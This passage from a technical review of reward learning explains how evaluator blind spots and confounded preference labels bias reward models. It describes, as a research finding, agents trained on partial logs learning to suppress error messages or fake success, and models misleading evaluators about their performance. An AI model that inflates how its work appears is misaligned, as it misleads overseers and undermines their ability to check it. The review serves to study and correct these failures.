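
- **Intervention effects.** The reviewer adds safeguards to programs that look risky. Those programs then crash less often than they otherwise would have, and a model may learn that risky-looking code is safe.
- **Selective labels.** Programs that the reviewer rejects never run, so they have no crash reports.
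- **Selection bias.** The reviewer rejects some kinds of program more than others. If most of the rejected ones are long, the model has little evidence about long programs.
- **Confounding.** The reviewer knows something unrecorded, such as that a client's server is fragile, which affects both the decision to deploy and the chance of a crash.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into a measurement step, which chooses a recorded quantity as a proxy for Y*, and a prediction step, which trains a model to predict that proxy. Testing on held-out labels checks only the prediction step, because Y* is missing from the held-out data as well. Developers therefore need other evidence for the measurement step. One aid is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which they imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. For example, a model that predicted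 hospital costs perfectly would still miss sick people who receive little care.

They also suggest checking a model's predictions against several proxies. This works only if the proxies go wrong in different ways. Total cost and avoidable cost, for example, both depend on whether patients can get to a hospital, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either one measures health.

### What evaluators believe about work they did not see

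The hospital's patients did not change their behaviour to suit the algorithm. A policy in training does change to suit its evaluators, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out where that leads when the evaluators see only part of what it did. Let s be the full history of a task, meaning everything that happened on the computer, and let G(s) be its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only a log, O(s). From it they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), a probability for each history s′ that might have produced the log. They then judge the log by the value they expect:

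G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over the possible histories s′.

The evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with G_obs in place of the true value. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluators had seen the full history. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, and the policy learns to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average true value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

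The two averages agree in the special case where evaluators know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly about the environment, because their errors about individual histories then cancel out. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. Even an evaluator who understood the policy at the start would have to update that understanding as training changed the policy.

They measure the evaluator's mistakes separately in each direction. The overestimation error of a history is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging over the histories that a policy π produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). They then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy:

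- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better, and evaluators overrate it by more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference. Evaluators underrate it by less, but it does worse work.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the meeting to plan, but spends the whole hour explaining. This leaves the adviser better informed but harms the project. Neither overjustification nor deceptive inflation requires intent by definition, so a policy can be deceptively inflating without representing the evaluator's beliefs.

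Their main theorem compares a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs with a policy π* that maximises J. If neither is also optimal by the other's standard, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof is short. For every history, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so for every policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so Ē⁺ must have risen or Ē⁻ must have fallen. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

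The theorem assumes that each history produces exactly one log, that evaluators choose in the way described, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the learned reward. It does not give the size of the loss. An overrated policy can still be a good choice. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training selects the best available policy even though evaluators overrate it, and another in which training selects a poor policy that evaluators underrate.

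### The software installation

In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages suppressed, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one.

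The evaluator reads the log. If it shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers (worth 1) or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure (worth −5). An evaluator who assigns probability h to a hidden failure therefore values this log at 1 − 6h. The table gives the average value of each policy for two combinations of h and the chance that the installation succeeds.

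| After the drivers, the agent | True value (50% chance of success, h = 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (10% chance of success, h = 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, normal logging is the best policy, but the evaluator rates hiding errors higher. Training on the evaluator's choices therefore selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because a visible failure is worth −4, and once h exceeds 5/6 a silent log looks worse than an error message.

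Suspicion does not help when the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The agent should then stop after the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator sees no installation output in the log and concludes that the agent probably hid errors. Training therefore selects the policy that attempts the installation with normal logging, because the error messages show that the agent hid nothing, which is a case of overjustification. With a more trusting evaluator, training would instead select the policy that hides errors. No value of h makes stopping look best, because an installation with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and the log shows a success if it works.

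In a companion example, the agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the log shows only failures. If having Python alone is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. A success with a long, detailed log is worth 4, because people dislike reading it. With a 50% chance of success, a quiet installation is worth 2 on average, a detailed one 1.5, and stopping after Python 0. An evaluator who thinks silence is 90% likely to mean success assigns a value of 4.5 to the log left when the agent stops, so the agent learns to do nothing. An evaluator who thinks it is 10% likely assigns that log 0.5, and the agent learns to produce the detailed log. Lang and colleagues trained policies in simulation across a range of beliefs and penalties. The behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four settings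 in the NumPy example.

Evaluators can't always avoid this error by choosing their answers more cleverly. Lang and colleagues show why with an example that translates easily into programming. Suppose an assistant can admit defeat, fake a result that always looks like a success, or do honest work that usually succeeds but sometimes visibly fails. Evaluators can't tell a real success from a fake one, or a failure from an admission of defeat. If they favour apparent success, the assistant does best by faking, which is the surest way to produce it. If they favour apparent defeat, the assistant does best by giving up. Honest work has the highest true value, but no answers the evaluators could give would make it the assistant's best choice.

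### When developers know the evaluator's beliefs

The natural repair is to model what the evaluator saw. Suppose the developers know B exactly and look for a value function whose expected values under B reproduce the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that another value function G̃ fits the choices as well as the true G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The constant c does not affect which policy is best. The set ker B contains every change in value that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log. The set im Γ contains the changes that summing rewards over the states in a history can produce. A change in both sets can alter which policy is best without altering any of the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of the two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the evaluator's comparisons determine the value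 function up to a constant, as they do when the evaluator sees everything.

The rewards in the CUDA example are ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the evaluator's choices determine only the average of their values. Both cases could be worth 10, or a success with normal logging could be worth 0 and a success with errors suppressed 20. A policy trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors, even if the developers had modelled the evaluator perfectly. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity because only one log has more than one possible explanation, and the other logs give enough information about the rewards to resolve the uncertainty.

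Lang and colleagues used a simulated evaluator to test belief-aware learning on both examples. For each example, they fitted rewards to the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories and then computed the best policy for those rewards.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's reading of a silent log | Standard learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
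| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard learning found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because ambiguity remained there too, so the theory accounts only for the two NumPy results. They also construct an example in which some value functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard learning does. Developers therefore need a safe way to choose among the value functions that fit, even when they know the evaluator's beliefs.

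### Errors in the model of the evaluator

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. The robustness theorem of Lang and colleagues covers small mistakes. If there is no ambiguity and the assumed beliefs differ from the true ones by at most a small amount ρ, the inferred values satisfy

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q.

The vertical bars denote overall size, and Q depends on the true beliefs. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound, but Q can be very large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

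In the NumPy example, misjudging the evaluators' belief by ten percentage points can be harmless or can change which policy looks best. Suppose the developers already know that stopping is worth 0 and want to infer the value of a quiet success, which is really 5, from how evaluators judge a silent log. If evaluators believe a silent log means success with 90% probability, they value the log at 4.5. Developers who assume 80% infer a value of 5.6, and the quiet installation still looks best. If evaluators instead believe the probability is 10%, they value the log at 0.5. Developers who assume 20% infer a value of 2.5. The quiet installation then seems worth 0.75, less than the 1.5 for the detailed log, so the overjustified policy looks best again.

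*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses more generally how far people's behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. Some departures, such as uniformly noisier choices, shrink all the inferred values by the same factor and preserve their order. A mistake about people's beliefs, however, changes some values more than others and can reverse their order.

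It is also unrealistic to suppose that people hold a probability for every possible history of a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they think in terms of features, such as whether a program is correct or readable. The true value of a history is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. In the paper's example, evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could attribute the reward to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

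Ambiguity disappears in this model when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose an evaluator always believes that readable programs are correct and unreadable ones are wrong. We can then infer the combined weight of the two features from their ratings, but not the weight of each. Adding a readable program that visibly crashes would make it possible to separate the weights, because the evaluator would see it as readable but wrong. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if weighted sums of the beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

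The developers' model can differ from the evaluator's own list of features, as long as it can represent every value function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, it can take the true model's place. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, provided that a linear map can translate those representations into the evaluator's features. The proposal is preliminary and has not been tested experimentally, and it relies on the AI model representing what the evaluator believes as well as what is true.

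### Tone, wording and unsettled preferences

Evaluators can form false beliefs about an answer even when they see all of it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that evaluators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. Adding more evaluators would not remove this bias, since they would tend to share it. A policy can also exploit the bias by being more assertive, without any additional factual knowledge. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

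In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether many ratings express a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person had no opinion to report. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot, based on which considerations the question brings to mind.

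Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they examined 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by the same person to nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, which asks how harmful a prompt is, 17% of the pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording had ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

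Some of this inconsistency is random and would average out over more ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of it leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may produce part of the link between consistency and higher scores. Consistent raters also aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would improve reward models.

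Repeating questions also fails to catch some systematic errors. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test but measure something other than what the developers intended.

Where people have no settled preference, the equation Y = V + b + u does not apply, because there is no V for the label to differ from. More data or a better model of beliefs can't recover V in these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between answers of clearly different quality, and most judgements of whether a program works are of this kind. Their critique applies more strongly to ratings of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

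### Would better-informed evaluators solve the problem?

In the CUDA example, showing evaluators more would solve the problem. If the system recorded every failed command somewhere the agent could not alter, evaluators could tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. The record helps because it distinguishes outcomes that differ in value but look the same to evaluators. Adding evaluators or making them more suspicious would not distinguish these outcomes.

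Lang and Forré also list obstacles besides access. An evaluator may see a complete mathematical proof but lack the skill to judge whether it is correct, or fully understand an outcome but be unable to quantify how much they value it. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which trained models misled people into overestimating the models' performance. These people had limited time or competence to check the models' answers and programs.

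In the hospital case, doctors had more information than the algorithm's score but corrected only a little of its bias. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, they received details from medical records and insurance claims and could decide whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules and other unrecorded factors also affected enrolment, so the doctors' judgement doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

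Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also question the AI system about what it did. This helps only if the answers are truthful, and training a policy on the same evaluators' approval rewards answers they like, whether or not those answers are true. Fully inspecting a sample of outputs avoids this problem but takes much more effort per output.

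## Missing context and confounded preferences

Even evaluators who see everything and judge it well can produce labels that mislead a reward model if the model's inputs omit something they took into account. Econometricians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias.

### The effect of leaving a variable out

Suppose evaluators rate programs according to

V = βX + γH + u,

where the reward model receives the feature X but not the feature H, and u is unrelated to both. The developers regress V on X alone. With plenty of data, the slope approaches the covariance of X and V divided by the variance of X:

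slope → β + γδ, where δ = Cov(X, H) / Var(X).

Here δ is the slope from a regression of H on X. The bias is therefore the effect of the missing variable times its association with the included one, and it is zero if either is zero. Developers who cannot measure H can still ask how large γ and δ would have to be to change a conclusion, which is the idea behind sensitivity analysis.

In the coding example, value depends on correctness alone, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. If the reward model receives length but not correctness, then β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so the model adds 0.5 to the reward for each standard deviation of length. The bias can also make a good feature look bad. Suppose comments are worth 0.2 per standard deviation, but the assistant comments most heavily on difficult code, which is more often wrong. If correctness falls by 0.4 for each standard deviation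 of comments, the model learns a weight of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and a policy trained on it will remove the comments.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports an experiment in which a reward model failed because it lacked a relevant variable. A simulated robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers generated preferences from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on that model. When the reward model received all the relevant features, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without observations of the food, success fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same features hidden succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so the robot could carry the food without observing it. The reward model, however, could not learn that food mattered. It gave more weight to the distance between spoon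 and mouth, and to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that have no bearing on the true reward. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

A policy can fail even when the reward model has every relevant feature. In another of the paper's feeding experiments, such a model, trained on 52,326 comparisons, predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences, but the policy fed the patient only 60.3% of the time. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model rewarded moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head.

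### A poor proxy or none

When developers cannot measure a missing variable well, they can include a poor proxy for it or leave it out. Michael Wickens and Bennett McCallum independently showed in 1972 that the poor proxy gives less bias in large samples if its error is classical. In the coding example, let λ be the reliability ratio of the tests and ρ the correlation between length and correctness. The false weight on length is then

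(false weight without the tests) × (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

The fraction is below 1 whenever the tests carry any information. With ρ = 0.5, tests with a reliability ratio of 0.5 reduce the false weight from 0.5 to the 0.29 found earlier.

Peter Frost pointed out in 1979 that the result depends on the proxy's error being unrelated to the included variables. Suppose long programs tend to come from requests with stricter tests, so that among equally correct programs the test score falls by 1 for each standard deviation of length. With the same random error of variance 1, the best-fitting weights are 0.43 on the test score and 0.71 on length. The weight on length now includes a correction for the harder tests that long programs face. Padding a program does not change its tests, so no drop in the test score offsets this weight. Each standard deviation of padding therefore raises the model's rating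 by 0.71, compared with 0.5 if the developers had ignored the tests.

Adding a proxy can also do harm if it removes one of two biases that were offsetting each other. Suppose longer programs are more often correct but also slower, and the slowness lowers value by 0.4 for each standard deviation of length. With correctness and slowness both unobserved, the weight on length is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If slowness depends only on length, adding a perfect measure of correctness moves the weight to −0.4. That is the right weight if padding slows a program down, but the right weight is zero for comments and blank lines, which don't. In small samples, a proxy can also make the other weights less precise if it is closely correlated with the included features and adds little information about value.

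### Differences in taste and confounders

A hidden variable can change people's judgements without biasing the average effect of a feature. Suppose half of the assistant's users are beginners and half are experts, and the reward model has no data on who is in which group. An explanation raises a beginner's rating of a program by 2 and lowers an expert's by 1. If developers add explanations at random, programs with an explanation score 0.5 higher on average. This is the true average effect, although it does not show that explanations make experts worse off.

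Now suppose explanations make no difference to anyone, but beginners rate everything 2 points higher than experts do. Explanations accompany 80% of the programs that beginners rate and 20% of those that experts rate. Beginners then supply 80% of the ratings for explained programs and 20% of the rest, so explanations appear to add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The type of user is a confounder because it affects both whether a program has an explanation and how people rate it. In the formula for omitted-variable bias, δ is 0.6 here, whereas it was 0 with the coin toss.

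Comparisons would remove this particular bias, since the same generous beginner judges both answers. They do not help when the confounder affects which answer wins, which can easily happen when users write their own prompts. Suppose that, among the users who disagree about explanations, beginners mostly ask for web pages and experts mostly ask for database code, and that the topic itself does not affect anyone's taste. The table shows the average effect of an explanation in the data as the link between user and topic grows stronger.

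| Share of web-page prompts from beginners, and of database prompts from experts | Apparent effect for web pages | Apparent effect for database code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 2.0 | −1.0 |

A reward model trained on the 90% data will learn that database questions should be answered with bare code. This suits most people who ask them, and the model will do well on held-out prompts from the same users, but it will fail beginners who need help with a database.

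To estimate the effect of an explanation from such data, researchers usually make three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the choice this user would make between these two answers. Unconfoundedness means that, given the recorded information, users' tastes are unrelated to which comparisons they judge. Positivity means that every kind of user sometimes judges every kind of comparison. If developers record who is a beginner, they can estimate the effect separately for each group and then average the two estimates. This works at 90%, but at 100% no beginner asks about databases, so positivity fails. Prompts are rarely identical, so in practice the groups have to overlap in the features the reward model uses.

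Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, add an adjustment for confounders to direct preference optimisation. The adjustment can correct only for recorded confounders. Randomly assigning prompts to evaluators would also deal with unrecorded ones, but the evaluators would then be judging answers to other people's questions. Developers who cannot randomise could use an instrumental variable instead.

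Some confounders would be hard to record. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how an unrecorded shift in a rater's state could pass through the reward model into the policy. For example, tired evaluators may prefer short answers, and a work schedule may put the database questions at the end of the day. In the penalised training described earlier, adding d to a reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(d/τ), so a shift of 0.2 multiplies them by about 7.4 when τ = 0.1. According to the paper, the real change depends on the model and the training procedure, so developers have to measure it.

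### Preference learning as an election

When evaluators give numerical ratings, differences in taste do not bias the average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the same is not true of choices. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is not given to the reward model, including the evaluator's identity, the instructions they were following and their lapses of reasoning.

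Siththaranjan and colleagues model an option a as having utility u(a, z) in context z, and the evaluator picks whichever option has the higher utility in the current context. The reward model's training data records which option won but not the context. They show that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that equals an option's average probability of beating the other options. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more actual wins must receive a higher score. The proof assumes that the data covers all pairs equally and that the model can give each option any score.

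Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who are poor and −1 to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Its average value is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But an answer with the information loses 80% of its comparisons with answers that omit it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

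The trouble goes beyond majorities outvoting minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which every majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, and preference learning still gets the order wrong. In terms of programs:

| Program | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
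| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Program A beats program B for 60% of users and program C for 60%, while B beats C for 90%. B has the highest Borda count because it beats C so reliably. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have won. The order of two programs can therefore depend on which other programs the developers included.

Borda count also gives evaluators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can vote for C over B, which lowers B's score without lowering A's.

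Preference learning does order options by expected utility when the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option, and small differences in utility can affect which one is preferred. Ordinary errors of judgement that follow a bell curve meet these conditions. The grant information does not, because its value varies far more between students than the value of other advice.

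Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the pattern with another result, which shows that an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile rank within each context, whereas expected utility averages the utilities themselves. If an option is already someone's favourite, making it ten times more valuable to them doesn't change its rank. They point out that this can be an advantage, since it may be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

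### When comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues needs only two options and two equally likely contexts. Option a is always worth 0. In one possible world, option b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In another world, it is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. In both worlds b wins half of the comparisons, so any deterministic algorithm must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one of them.

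Real evaluators are noisy, and how consistently they choose reflects the strength of their preferences, because people choose more consistently when the difference is large. This distinguishes the two worlds in the proof, but not every pair of worlds. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the values above, the answer with grant information wins 41.5% of the time. It would win equally often if every student valued the information at −0.34, even though the average value would then be negative instead of positive.

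Data on strength of preference can help. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the expected utility, provided that the ratings are on a common scale. Response times may also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone are not enough for a reward model to adapt to every new kind of user, and adds response times to the data. It uses a standard model of decisions in which evidence drifts towards one answer at a speed equal to the reward gap v, with random jitter, until it reaches +½ or −½. The average end point divided by the average time then equals v. For example, someone with v = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, so the average end point is 0.38. The average time is 0.19 units, and 0.38 / 0.19 = 2.

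This works for people who share the same values, and the paper assumes several annotators of each type, so developers still need to know which labels come from the same type. Pooling everyone brings the bias back, because slow decisions count for more in the average time. In the grant example, poor students decide in 0.05 units of time and the others in 0.23. The pooled calculation gives a negative value for the grant information, although its true average is 1.2.

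### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Evaluators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless answer in the other. A reward model trained on both parts does not receive the instruction that evaluators followed for each label, so the instruction is hidden context.

At first, the instruction could be guessed from the prompt. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the combined model learned to apply a different standard to each kind of prompt. This is the same kind of confounding as between users and topics. To remove it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original evaluators,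 it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content). The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. The harmlessness model judged helpfulness with 49.5% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one.

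To detect hidden context without knowing what it is, the paper introduces distributional preference learning, which fits a range of values to each answer instead of a single score. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of variation that the recorded features explain is then

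r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²).

A low r² suggests that something unrecorded affects the labels. The second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten fixed values.

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², ten fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect that the combined data has more hidden context. The r² value itself is much less informative, since it falls from 0.89 to 0.63 on the same helpfulness data when the assumed shape changes. Another reason for caution is that comparisons alone provably cannot determine both the mean and the spread of a reward.

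The researchers also used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious, scoring each answer at the first percentile of its range. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tend to score high on one standard and low on the other, so they have wide ranges. With ten fixed values, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the harmful answer fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This safeguard is useful when disagreement signals danger, but it would make matters worse in the student example. The grant information also has a wide range, with a low end of −1, its value to wealthier students, so a cautious reward model would still leave it out.

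### Who responds, and who writes the answers

A chat service can also learn from what users do with its answers, but it gets no data from users who do nothing. Suppose beginners and experts disagree about explanations as before, but experts give feedback four times as often. Experts then supply 80% of the labels, and the average effect of an explanation appears to be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 instead of 0.5.

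In *ImplicitRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study reward models for this kind of data. The conference version, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describes two difficulties with clicks, copies and skips. The data contain no clear negatives, because a user who skips an answer may have disliked it or may have just moved on. Answers also differ in how likely they are to draw feedback. For example, suppose two programs each satisfy 60% of users, but satisfied users copy the short one half the time and the long one a quarter of the time. The copy rates are 30% and 15%, so the short program looks twice as good.

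If developers know these response rates, they can divide the copy rates by them and recover the 60% satisfaction rate for both programs. But they can't work out the response rates from the copies alone. A copy rate of 15% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and a quarter of those copied the program, or that 15% were satisfied and all of them copied it. To tell which, developers need to make an assumption or measure some users' satisfaction directly.

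The model in training can be a source of confounding because it usually writes the answers that evaluators compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies how training can amplify a model's biases through this loop. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and it mentions a brand in 70% of the good answers and 30% of the poor ones. Evaluators care only about quality. If the reward model cannot measure quality, a brand mention appears to be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference between a good and a poor answer. This is omitted-variable bias again, but here the policy's own behavior determines δ.

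According to a summary by the AI Accelerator Institute, the researchers tested the effect with specific keywords, sexist framing, brand promotion and attempts to gain influence over the user. They found that the bias compounded over repeated rounds of training, and that existing remedies could not fully remove it without making the answers worse. The institute recommends scoring quality separately from tone and ideology. It also suggests direct preference optimisation, which removes the separate reward model, but acknowledges that the problem in the data would remain.

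### Separating causes from correlates

Developers can remove the correlation between quality and a known irrelevant feature by varying the feature themselves. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from length, and train the reward model on them. Developers could use the same approach to add or remove brand mentions at random. Someone has to identify the feature first, and the rewriting must not change anything else that evaluators value.

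Other methods are designed to find the irrelevant features automatically. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first, which they call causal. They train a second predictor to infer the preference from the other part, and train the representation to prevent it from succeeding. They report better reward models on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

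However, without outside knowledge, the method cannot separate causes of the label from causes of value, because training defines the causal part as whatever is needed to predict the labels. In the example with unreliable tests, length added no value but raised the share of variance explained from 50% to 57%, so a representation that predicts the labels as well as possible has to keep it. If evaluators like long answers, length also causes their choices.

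Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, bring in some outside knowledge by assuming that irrelevant features do not depend on what the prompt asks for. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from an answer. Four answers to the same prompt share its intent but vary in style, which encourages the decoder to ignore style. They then use the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%.

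The decoder favoured the original answer over a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases, but it was close to chance at identifying which of two answers people preferred. It detects whether an answer is on topic, which is only one part of quality. Lu and colleagues switch off the signal for some safety examples, because a proper refusal looks off topic. The independence assumption is also doubtful for length, since difficult requests often need longer answers.

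Asking evaluators for their reasons provides information that cannot be recovered from the labels alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains reward models on preferences and the stated reason for each. The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions differed from training. In the coding example, an evaluator could write that a program failed because the client's software is too old to run it, and the reward model would no longer have to attribute the rejection to the program's length. A stated reason helps only if it is the real one, and people cannot report influences they did not notice.

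## What happens when a mismeasured objective is optimised

Developers fit a reward model to existing outputs and then use it to choose or produce new ones. The model's scores can track value well across the existing outputs but badly among the highest-scoring new ones, because an output is more likely to score highly if the model overrates it.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the assistant writes 100 programs for one request and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Each program's true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error from the same curve. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning program scores about 3.5. The reliability ratio is 0.5, so a program's expected true value is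 half its score, or about 1.8 for the winner.

The rest of the winner's score is luck. If the developers scored it again with a fresh error, it would get about 1.8 on average. Statisticians call this drop regression toward the mean. The original score overstates how good the winner is, but the developers have still made the right choice, because the program with the highest score also has the highest expected value. Searching more widely also helps, since the best of 10,000 programs scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7.

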